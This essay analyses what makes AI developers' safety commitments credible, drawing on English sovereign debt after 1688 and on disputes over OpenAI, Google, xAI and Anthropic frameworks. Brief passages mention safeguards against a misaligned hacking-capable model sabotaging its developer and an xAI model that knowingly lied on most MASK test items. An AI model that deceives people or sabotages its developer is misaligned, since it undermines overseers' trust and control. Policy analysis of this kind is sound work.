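# What makes AI developers' safety commitments credible to distant outsiders: lessons from English sovereign debt after 1688

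## Background: royal debts, safety promises and the problem of belief

A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to expect the promiser to keep, even when the promiser would gain by breaking it. Governments need to make one whenever they borrow. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, now face a similar need. Since 2023 they have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and hold them back if safeguards are missing. Governments and developers are both powerful and will later have reasons to break their promises, and the people who rely on those promises can do little to enforce them. The standard historical case is England, where the Crown had a long record of cheating its lenders by the 1670s yet borrowed unprecedented sums in the 1690s. Economic historians still disagree about what changed.

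*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when other actors believe that the promiser will follow through. But people can believe wrongly, as the lenders to several English kings did. A stricter definition also requires that they have good reason for their belief. A borrower who mortgages a house gives the lender such a reason, because the borrower would lose the house by defaulting.

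Doubt about a promise usually comes from time inconsistency, which means the promise is worth making now but worth breaking later. A king at war gains by offering lenders 10 percent, and once he has their money he gains by not paying. North and Weingast write in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that something has to stop the ruler from ignoring the agreement and keeping the money. One possible safeguard is a veto point, a person or body that must consent to a change of policy. If the king needs Parliament's vote to cut the interest on a loan, Parliament is a veto point, but it protects lenders only to the extent that its members want them paid.

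A promise-holder is anyone who loses if the promiser defaults, such as a holder of Crown debt or a member of the public exposed to AI risk. Most members of the public are also distant outsiders, meaning they have no inside access to a developer and no direct power over it. Many regulators are in the same position.

### The Crown and its lenders, 1603 to 1715

When the Stuarts took the English throne in 1603, custom required the king to pay for government much as he paid for his household, out of Crown lands, customs duties and feudal dues. Parliament voted taxes mainly for wars. The king's income did not cover his spending. In 1617, according to North and Weingast, revenue was £450,000 and spending was £486,000. Kings covered such gaps partly by selling land, which reduced their later revenue.

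They also borrowed. In 1617 James I raised just under £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. When the year was up he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He demanded renewal again in each of the following years, without paying interest, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628, when his son Charles I was king. Few people would lend willingly on such terms, and the Stuarts obtained most of their loans under threat, which is why historians speak of forced loans. Leading men who refused to contribute to the loan of 1626 went to prison or faced being sent abroad on military service. Cheated lenders were also unlikely to win in court, because the king could dismiss judges at will, and two chief justices lost their posts after ruling against the Crown.

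Quarrels over money, religion and the king's powers led to civil war in 1642. England then spent eleven years without a king before the Stuarts returned in 1660. Charles II found lenders again, chiefly London goldsmiths who took deposits from the public and lent them on. In 1672 he suspended repayment of more than a million pounds of this debt, in what is known as the Stop of the Exchequer. The goldsmiths received long-term loans in exchange for their short-term notes, and in 1688 the Crown still owed them much of the interest. The episode is evidence that the king could default, but also that lenders had trusted him enough to let him borrow more than a million pounds.

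Charles's brother James II turned on his own supporters as well as his opponents. In the Revolution of 1688 the Dutch prince William of Orange drove him out, and Parliament gave the crown to William and his wife Mary, James's daughter. The settlement restored Parliament's exclusive authority over new taxes, and Parliament soon gained the right to audit how the king spent them. William needed money for a war with France that lasted from 1689 to 1697, and Parliament's members were willing to raise it on certain conditions.

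Their main device was funded debt, which is long-term government borrowing whose interest comes from taxes that a law sets aside for the purpose. With each new long-term loan, Parliament authorised a new tax and earmarked the receipts for the lenders' interest, so the king was no longer free to decide each year whether to pay. The first large loan on this plan, for £1,000,000, came in 1693. It paid 14 percent a year and was backed by additional excise duties (taxes on goods sold at home). Several of the new taxes brought in less than the interest due, and lenders bore that risk until 1698, when the government set up a separate fund to cover the shortfalls.

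By 1694 the money from the first loan had run out. To raise another £1,200,000, the government invited the subscribers to form a company, the Bank of England, which would also handle the government's loan accounts. The organisers feared the money would come in slowly, but investors put up a third of it on the first day and all of it within a fortnight.

These investors were mostly merchants, financiers and other people with savings in and around London. North and Weingast stress that Parliament represented owners of wealth, so the body that could block a default answered to the sort of people who would suffer from one. But the overlap was only partial, because many members of Parliament were country landowners who paid the taxes and had lent the government little or nothing.

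Party politics reflected that division. The Whigs drew support from commercial and financial interests, some great landowners, and Protestants outside the Church of England, while the Tories represented much of the landed gentry. The two parties alternated in power for a quarter of a century. After George I came to the throne in 1714, the Whigs won the election of 1715 and dominated government for more than four decades.

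### What AI developers have promised

In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out what the signatories undertook to do:

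- test their models by having people inside and outside the company attack them;
- share information about dangers with governments and one another;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated content;
- report publicly on what their models can do and how safe they are;
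- study risks to society;
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July text covered only future models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies said they intended to keep to it until regulation on the same subjects came into force, but nobody set up a way to monitor whether they did.

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with the British and South Korean governments. The signatories included the large American developers, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists the main commitments. Each company would publish a safety framework before a further summit in France in early 2025,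 stating the point at which a severe risk became intolerable. In the extreme, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below that point. Four more companies have signed since.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it will then apply. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework.

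Most of these policies rest on if-then commitments. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further training if it needs time to meet that requirement. In the primer's example, a model could coach a malicious amateur through making a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The developer may then release the model only in a form that reliably prevents even determined users from getting that help. It must also store the weights where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to reach them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or keep it.

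OpenAI has made a similar promise. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025), a comparison by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, quotes the passage. OpenAI rates a model's capability "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

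The comparison with royal debt is weaker here, because a lender knew exactly whether the king had paid on time and in full. The decisive test of a model would be to have amateurs build a real weapon with its help. Nobody can run that test, so developers rely on substitutes such as harmless laboratory tasks or written questions about biology. The word "sufficiently" also has no numerical definition.

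Zhu (2026) collected every public version of developers' safety frameworks for *Silent Revision* and found that twelve developers had published one by September 2026. METR had counted the same number in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. All twelve are among the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments, so eight signatories have no framework of the promised kind. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, puts the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu among those eight. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading companies, still found no published framework at Zhipu (now called Z.ai) in July 2026. It also found none at Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, which had not signed at Seoul.

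A safety framework does not have to include a promise to stop. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. The Future of Life Institute reports that four of the biggest developers have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

Frameworks are no longer purely voluntary everywhere. Since 1 January 2026, a California statute, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to maintain one and send each update to the EU's AI Office. Both list subjects that a framework must cover but leave developers a great deal of say over what they promise. They therefore answer only part of the complaint in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*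 (2026) that, under voluntary commitments, developers define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standard and revise the commitments alone. The early Stuarts had much the same freedom over their loans.

### Three explanations of 1688, and their use for AI

The parliamentary-control explanation, which North and Weingast made famous, is that the Crown became a trustworthy borrower because it could no longer change the terms of a loan without Parliament's consent. The partisan explanation is that this requirement protected lenders only when their allies, the Whigs, controlled Parliament. The third explanation, slow financial change, is that the important improvements were more technical than political and built up gradually from the Civil War onwards, so 1688 itself changed little. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, attributes versions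 of this view to Patrick O'Brien, Stephan Epstein and Peter Murrell, but regards the Revolution as a real break, though for somewhat different reasons from North and Weingast's.

The lesson for AI developers depends on which explanation is right. If parliamentary control made lenders trust the government, a developer can earn trust by giving someone outside the company the power to block changes to its safety framework. If the partisan account is right, that power helps little unless the people who hold it side with those whom a broken promise would hurt. If slow change explains the record, no single reform would have won lenders over quickly, and safety frameworks, which are three years old, may be too new for anyone to believe.

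Hall, a political economist at Stanford, has already applied the English case to AI in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026). Hall retells North and Weingast's story and draws from it the principle that constraints must be self-enforcing, meaning that the main parties still have reason to comply after they have struck the bargain. The essay applies this principle to the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. Anthropic drafts, interprets and enforces that document and can rewrite it whenever it likes. Hall likens this to the rule of Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose tolerant policies did not bind his successors. The argument is persuasive about who controls the document. But Hall worries mainly about dictatorship rather than broken safety promises, and accepts North and Weingast's account without discussing the figures on borrowing or the rival explanations. If the partisan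 account is right, an outside body with a veto could formally satisfy Hall's principle and still let the promise lapse.

Competition pushes AI developers to loosen their safety commitments much as war pushed kings towards default, because a company that weakens its standards gives its rivals a commercial reason to follow. Other parts of the English case have no obvious counterpart in AI. Investors in the 1690s could refuse to lend, but the public cannot opt out of its share of the risk from AI. Most of those investors also lived under the Parliament that backed their loans, while developers release their models across the world, and most people exposed to them have no vote in the country where the developer is based.

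## When concern for reputation is enough, and when it fails

A king whom no court could compel to repay a loan still had a reason to do so, because he would probably want another. Economists call this the repeated-dealing argument. It applies even without a parliament or central bank, as long as whoever makes the promise expects to deal again with people who remember whether it was kept. AI developers have a similar reason to keep their word, since a company that breaks a safety promise may lose customers, staff or the goodwill of regulators.

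Let G be the one-time gain from breaking the promise and B the yearly value of other people's trust. A benefit next year counts for only a fraction d of the same benefit today, a benefit the year after counts for d², and so on. If nobody ever trusts a promise-breaker again, breaking the promise costs dB + d²B + d³B and so on without end, which adds up to dB/(1 − d). The promiser therefore keeps its word as long as

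G ≤ dB/(1 − d).

The weight d is the promiser's patience, meaning how much the promiser would value next year if certain to see it, multiplied by the chance of surviving that long. Suppose that G is 10, B is 1 and patience is 0.97. A king with a 0.99 chance of keeping his throne each year has a d of about 0.96. The right side is then about 24, so he repays. If war or rebellion cuts his yearly chance to 0.85, d drops to about 0.82 and the right side to about 4.7. He now defaults, although the loan and the lenders are the same. He starts to default once his yearly chance falls below roughly 0.94.

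The result also depends heavily on the assumption that lenders never forgive a default. Even the secure king would lose only about 4.4 from five years without credit, less than half of what he gains by defaulting. Lenders would have to refuse him for 14 years to leave him worse off, and any one of them could profit by lending to him again sooner.

### How the Stuarts treated their lenders

North and Weingast doubt that reputation could have held early modern kings to their word, mainly because those kings were so often at war. Wars were becoming more expensive, and a ruler who might lose his throne cared little about his credit ten years later. Reputation could also fail when a ruler had less need of a particular lender. Medieval rulers mostly honoured their debts, but several large confiscations followed the arrival of a richer source of funds. Edward I of England seized the wealth of the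 Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale. Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars, a rich religious order, in similar circumstances.

The prospect of future borrowing did little to restrain the early Stuarts. North and Weingast list four forced loans, and the Crown broke the terms of every one.

| Loan | Amount | Yearly interest | Arrears |
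|---|---|---|---|
| 1604–05 | £111,891 | 10% | About £20,360 unpaid in December 1609 |
| 1611–12 | £116,381 | 10% | £112,000 unpaid in July 1616 |
| 1617 | £96,466 | 10%, which the Crown cut to 8% in 1624 | Unpaid until 1628 |
| 1625 | £60,000 | 8% | Unpaid until 1628 |

Crown lands secured the 1625 loan, and from 1624 the 1617 loan as well, but neither set of lenders got its money on time.

War explains only some of this. England was at peace for most of James I's reign, and the first three loans date from peaceful years. Compulsion is a likelier explanation for those three. Repeated dealing restrains a borrower because lenders can refuse to lend again, but James could threaten his lenders, so a bad reputation hurt him less than it would have hurt a merchant. By the 1630s, the Crown could not borrow at all, in London or abroad. Lenders had imposed the punishment that the argument relies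 on, but the prospect of it had not deterred James or Charles.

The Stop of the Exchequer in 1672 is a fairer test, because the goldsmiths had lent to Charles II willingly. It is close to the worked example. Charles paid while times were easy and stopped when he was short of money and preparing for war with the Dutch, which made cash in hand worth more to him than later credit. He rescheduled the debt instead of simply disowning it, which suggests that he still placed some value on being able to borrow again.

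### Why even a patient borrower may default

In the worked example, a patient and secure king repays. Bulow and Rogoff (1988), in *Sovereign Debt*, argue that even this is too optimistic. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, a small country cannot borrow abroad on its reputation for repayment, however patient its government is.

In the model, a country borrows to even out good years and bad ones. It pays its lenders when its income is high and receives money from them when its income is low. If it defaults, the worst the lenders can do is refuse to lend again. But the country can still save abroad, and it can buy insurance against bad years if it pays in advance.

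In Bulow and Rogoff's proof, the government stops paying when its debt is largest relative to the market value of the country's future output, and deposits the money with a foreign insurer instead. In return, the insurer agrees to pay out in bad years, much as the old loans did. Bulow and Rogoff show that the government can renew this arrangement every year for less than the lenders would have required, so default leaves it better off. Lenders can see that such a moment will come, so they do not lend. In the inequality above, B falls to zero, because the borrower can buy elsewhere whatever the lenders' trust used to provide.

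A second theorem covers lenders who can do direct damage, for instance by disrupting the defaulter's trade. The country can then borrow, but never more than the expected value of those penalties, and a good reputation does not raise that limit. Niepelt's *Why Do Sovereigns Repay External Debt?* gives one observation in favour of this view. It matters in practice which country's law governs a loan, and it would not if reputation were the only reason to repay.

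The result requires a reliable foreign insurer, so Bulow and Rogoff assume that courts in the insurer's own country will enforce the contract. They also accept that a default might damage a country's standing outside the loan market, perhaps by setting off a tariff war. That threat could support some lending, up to what the tariff war would cost the country.

Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, cites both this result and the short horizons of insecure rulers, and concludes that reputation probably did little to constrain English and French monarchs. Short horizons seem the better explanation for the Stuarts, because a king who defaults to pay for a fleet spends the money at once and has nothing left to deposit with an insurer. In North and Weingast's account, political institutions supplement reputation by restraining the ruler in emergencies when reputation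 alone is too weak to do so.

### What shortens a developer's horizon

For a developer, G is the gain from skipping a promised safeguard, such as an earlier release or more computing power for its products. B is harder to identify. The Crown's lenders could withhold money after a default, but being exposed to AI risk doesn't give the public anything to withhold. A developer's customers could punish a breach, but many of them would welcome a more capable model sooner. Bulow and Rogoff's reasoning applies here, since a company with the best model on the market can attract business and investment without much public trust.

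For a developer, survival means staying among the leaders, and rivals constantly threaten that position. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma: all the companies would be better off if all were careful, but each can gain market share by being less careful than the rest. Investors add to the pressure, because training a leading model takes enormous sums and they can move their money to a competitor. Some managers also believe that the next few years will decide which companies matter, which gives them little reason to protect a reputation for the years afterwards. A developer that sees a 15 percent chance each year of dropping out of the leading group is in the same position as the king with odds of 0.85. Competition also raises G, because the same delay hurts a developer more when a rival is close behind.

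Wildeford cites Google as an example of a company that broke its promise. In 2018, after employee protests, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It withdrew that promise in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. But Wildeford also sees some force in voluntary promises. Courts in negligence cases often ask what similar companies normally do, so a safety practice that begins as a voluntary promise can become a standard by which a court holds a careless company liable. Such damages would penalize the company directly, even if people later forgot what it had done.

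Repeated dealing has a further weakness with AI that it did not have with loans. Lenders who lost their money in 1672 could refuse the next request for a loan, but if a developer's broken promise led to a catastrophe, outsiders might have no later chance to punish the developer.

### OpenAI's computing pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) quotes OpenAI's central promise to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run models, and every team in such a company wants more.

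The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never kept the promise. They said the company's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though its total allocation never came close to the promised fifth.

Quartz reported that one of these people said OpenAI had never settled whether the pledge meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year for four years. In a later letter, OpenAI said the pledge was for AI safety work generally. That is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which promised the compute to the new team's effort. The lenders of 1617 were at least promised a specific sum, rate and date. A promise with looser terms is easier to break, because the promiser can deny having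 broken it.

The episode fits the inequality well enough. Chips that the team did not get could go to products immediately, while any loss of trust would come later and only if someone talked. But the evidence comes from unnamed insiders, covers one company in one year, and does not show whether OpenAI's leaders ever intended to keep the promise.

### A promise that depends on rivals

OpenAI has since written the pressure of competition into its safety framework. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which accompanied the April 2025 version, deals with the case in which another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI then "may adjust" its own requirements. It undertakes to do four things if it uses this option:

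- confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment in public;
- assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The clause drew criticism at once, as Fortune (2025) reported, but it has some merit. Nobody may believe a promise to hold back regardless of what rivals do, and a developer that names its exception in advance is at least candid about when its horizon will shorten. Outsiders would also learn from a public acknowledgement that the promise had changed.

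A developer that uses an exception has not broken its promise, so it may lose little reputation. A loan contract that let Charles II suspend interest whenever the king of France did the same would have been honest, but few goldsmiths would have lent under it. The least careful developer with a high-risk system can trigger OpenAI's exception. OpenAI then judges whether the risks have changed and whether its own adjustment is safe. Of the four conditions, outsiders can easily check only the public acknowledgement.

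The Preparedness Framework was still in force in the spring of 2026, and the clause presumably was too. In a 28 May notice about a separate document for meeting legal requirements, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

### A promise kept at a price

So far we have assumed that the promiser only calculates its own advantage and doesn't care about the promise itself. Real promisers vary in how much they care, and outsiders can learn something about which kind they face by watching what a promiser gives up to keep its word. Economists call an action a costly signal if it would require too great a sacrifice from someone who only wanted to look trustworthy.

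Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be committed to its promise or opportunistic. Either kind will keep an easy promise nine times out of ten, so the observer learns nothing from seeing it kept. If keeping the promise comes to require a large sacrifice, the committed developer still keeps it nine times out of ten, but the opportunist keeps it only two times in ten. Seeing it kept should then raise the observer's confidence that the developer is committed from 50 to about 82 percent.

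Costly signals can also count against a company. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that if Leike and other safety staff who left OpenAI sincerely believed AI was a grave danger, they were giving up perhaps their best chance to do something about it. Lawfare took their departure as evidence that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to safety work.

Anthropic sent the most expensive signal in the other direction in February 2026. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the federal trial court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms for the Department of War, the Pentagon's current name for itself, had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to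 permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either invoke emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without limits or designate it a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused publicly on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

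Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million, but the company feared that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts. The court suspended the measures on 26 March, which limited the damage. On 27 August it ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The ruling permanently blocked the designation, but MeriTalk reported that the department could still lawfully choose another vendor.

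The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, however, upheld a parallel exclusion under another statute on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Two of the three judges held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, and not because of the company's views on regulation. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

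The two courts disagree about why Anthropic was penalized. On the appeals court's view, Anthropic was excluded because it kept the limits. The California court found that the refusal alone would not have brought on the wider measures, in which case a company that refused quietly might have lost only its contracts. Either way, Anthropic had heard the threat two days before Amodei refused, and the strength of the refusal as a signal depends on what the company expected to lose. It may have expected the courts to reverse the penalties, or hoped that its stand would attract customers and recruits. Those possibilities make the refusal weaker evidence of commitment, but it is still evidence, because an opportunistic company would have had a strong reason to sign.

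The refusal supports the fairly narrow belief that Anthropic will not easily sign away the usage limits it cares about most. It does not prove that the department obeyed those limits. The California court noted that the limits were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the department used Claude. The refusal also could not prevent another company's model from doing the same work.

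Anthropic's refusal to give way to the Pentagon over two usage limits is even weaker evidence about promises to stop training. A developer that turns away a customer, even a very large one, can keep building its next model and selling to everyone else. A developer that stops training risks losing its place among the leaders and the future income that made its reputation worth protecting. It therefore has more to gain from breaking its promise, and a shorter horizon. Anthropic itself has dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

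## Whether outsiders can see that a promise was kept

When James I did not repay the principal of the 1617 loan by its due date, his lenders could all see that he had defaulted. A developer's safety promise is often harder to check because it has no deadline or measurable standard, and the developer may hold the only record of what it did.

That weakens the repeated-dealing argument, because people cannot punish a breach they do not notice. Suppose outsiders notice a breach with probability q and everything else stays as before. The promiser then keeps its word as long as

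G ≤ q × dB/(1 − d).

The secure king in the earlier example would gain 10 by defaulting and lose about 24 from the loss of trust. He now defaults if he puts the chance of discovery, q, below about 41 percent. False accusations make default more likely because paying protects him less. If outsiders would also blame him with probability f when he had paid, he defaults if q − f is below the same threshold. With a 60 percent chance of blame if he defaults and a 30 percent chance if he pays, the difference is 30 points, so even this king defaults. A vague promise lowers q and raises f, since critics cannot prove a breach and the promiser cannot prove that it complied.

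### What the scorecards measure

The newest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a panel of experts graded companies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The panel thought that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sounded more reassuring in public than their companies' commercial conduct and lobbying justified, and it called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The grades are the experts' overall judgements and do not establish which promises a company kept.

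Few people have tried to check whether AI developers kept their safety promises. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside checks on compliance with safety frameworks remain limited because most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standard audit exists. The most detailed promise-by-promise check is still the study by Wang and colleagues, which covers the older White House commitments.

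The researchers broke the eight commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They then answered each question for 16 companies, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-question pairs and agreed on 363, or 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement arose because the wording of the commitments left the scorers unsure what a company had to do.

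The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80. Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent. It was the last to sign, so it had less time to publish anything. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best on this commitment, and each documented two of the three measures the researchers looked for.

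A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence to award the point, which does not prove that the company broke its commitment. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish what they were doing, and a company may have good reason not to reveal its security measures to potential attackers. Some of the eleven companies also develop few models of their own and have little to protect. But the three highest-scoring companies published something about their security without apparent harm, so the others could probably have said more.

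A point does not prove compliance either. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct contradicted it. Fourteen companies got full marks for helping people recognise AI-generated content, many of them because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. The study is therefore much better evidence of how much the public could check at the end of 2024 than of how the companies behaved.

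Safety frameworks are longer and more technical than the White House commitments, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found many of their commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks against risk-management standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18 percent.

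Developers also change the text of their commitments. Zhu traced 392 material changes across eight revisions for which the developer had published some explanation. For 64 percent of the changes, a reader of the explanation could not have learned which commitment had changed and in what direction. The figure falls to 30 percent if the explanation only has to mention the general type of commitment. Developers were more likely to leave a change unexplained when it weakened a commitment than when it strengthened one. Google DeepMind, for example, once set a threshold at AI "substantially accelerating" research, "e.g. 2x" the pace of 2020–2024. It later dropped the number and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. AI models did much of the classifying for this study and only Zhu checked it by hand, so the examples are more reliable than the percentages. Still,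 an outsider who wants to know whether a developer kept its promise may first have to work out which promise was in force.

### Three disputed releases

The Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, has accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of failing to follow their own frameworks. The group wants stricter rules, so it has an interest in finding breaches. Outsiders can check the charge against OpenAI in the company's own documents. The facts about Google and xAI come from *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article Gallagher wrote for the group.

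OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the risk and the required safeguards for each dangerous level of capability. A model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. The framework then requires protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and the worry is that one skilled at hacking could sabotage the company from inside.

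On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It put safeguards in place against misuse by customers, but its protection against misalignment was more limited. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the release, says the company was monitoring its own staff's use of the model, but not in a way that could stop harm as it happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal risks.

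The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore the California law that requires large developers to follow theirs. OpenAI had already defended itself in the system card, where it said it had "recently realized" that the framework was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that the model had not shown such autonomy in substitute tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. California's attorney general would not comment on whether there was an investigation.

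The framework's wording favours the critics. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the risk column, where it helps explain how a model might escape OpenAI's control, but the safeguards column contains no such condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, before anyone had a stake in this release, also said that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI's reading is not absurd, because a model that cannot act alone for long would be bad at sabotage. But even if it is right, outsiders cannot tell whether the company complied. OpenAI admits that it has no robust test for long-range autonomy, and elsewhere in the same system card it describes the model's hacking results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy".

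Google's framework, as Gallagher quotes it, calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The updated Deep Think scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further evaluations by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

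The inference is plausible but unproven. The comparison of scores also exaggerates the change, because it compares an update to Deep Think with a model that spends less time on each problem, rather than with the previous Deep Think. Google may well have kept its promise. In the words Gallagher quotes, Google commits to evaluate, and it says that it did, but the public has no evidence of this beyond Google's own statement.

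The charge against xAI is easier to judge because the promise contained a number. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models knowingly make false statements. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher replies that a dishonest coding model may be more dangerous than a dishonest chatbot, since it takes actions as well as answering questions. If the limit was as general as Gallagher's summary of it, xAI broke it. Outsiders could raise the charge without seeing inside the company, and the only question left was which models the promise covered.

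### When tests cannot settle the question

Clearer drafting would have prevented much of the argument over OpenAI and xAI, but it would not help when nobody, including the developer, knows whether a model has the dangerous capability that is supposed to trigger the safeguards. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity" in its announcement of the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

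In biology, for example, Anthropic's models now pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high, because answering questions about pathogens is much easier than helping someone to make one. Anthropic therefore supported a large trial of real laboratory work. The results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

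A test is informative only if dangerous and harmless models tend to get different results. Suppose 95 percent of the models that could help an attacker pass a quick biology test, and so do 85 percent of those that could not. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of model equally likely should, after a pass, put the chance of danger at only about 53 percent. When most models failed such tests, a failure was good evidence that a model was harmless. Now that nearly all pass, the results provide very little information.

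When it is unclear whether a model has reached the threshold, an if-then commitment is like a loan that falls due when the king can afford it. He can always say he is too poor to pay, and his lenders cannot check his accounts. Anthropic says that it has applied the safeguards anyway in such cases, to be cautious. OpenAI did the same when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Such caution is easier when the safeguards are fairly cheap. Anthropic reports that its present safeguards came at a reasonable cost, but warns that one company may be unable to reach the next levels of safeguards alone.

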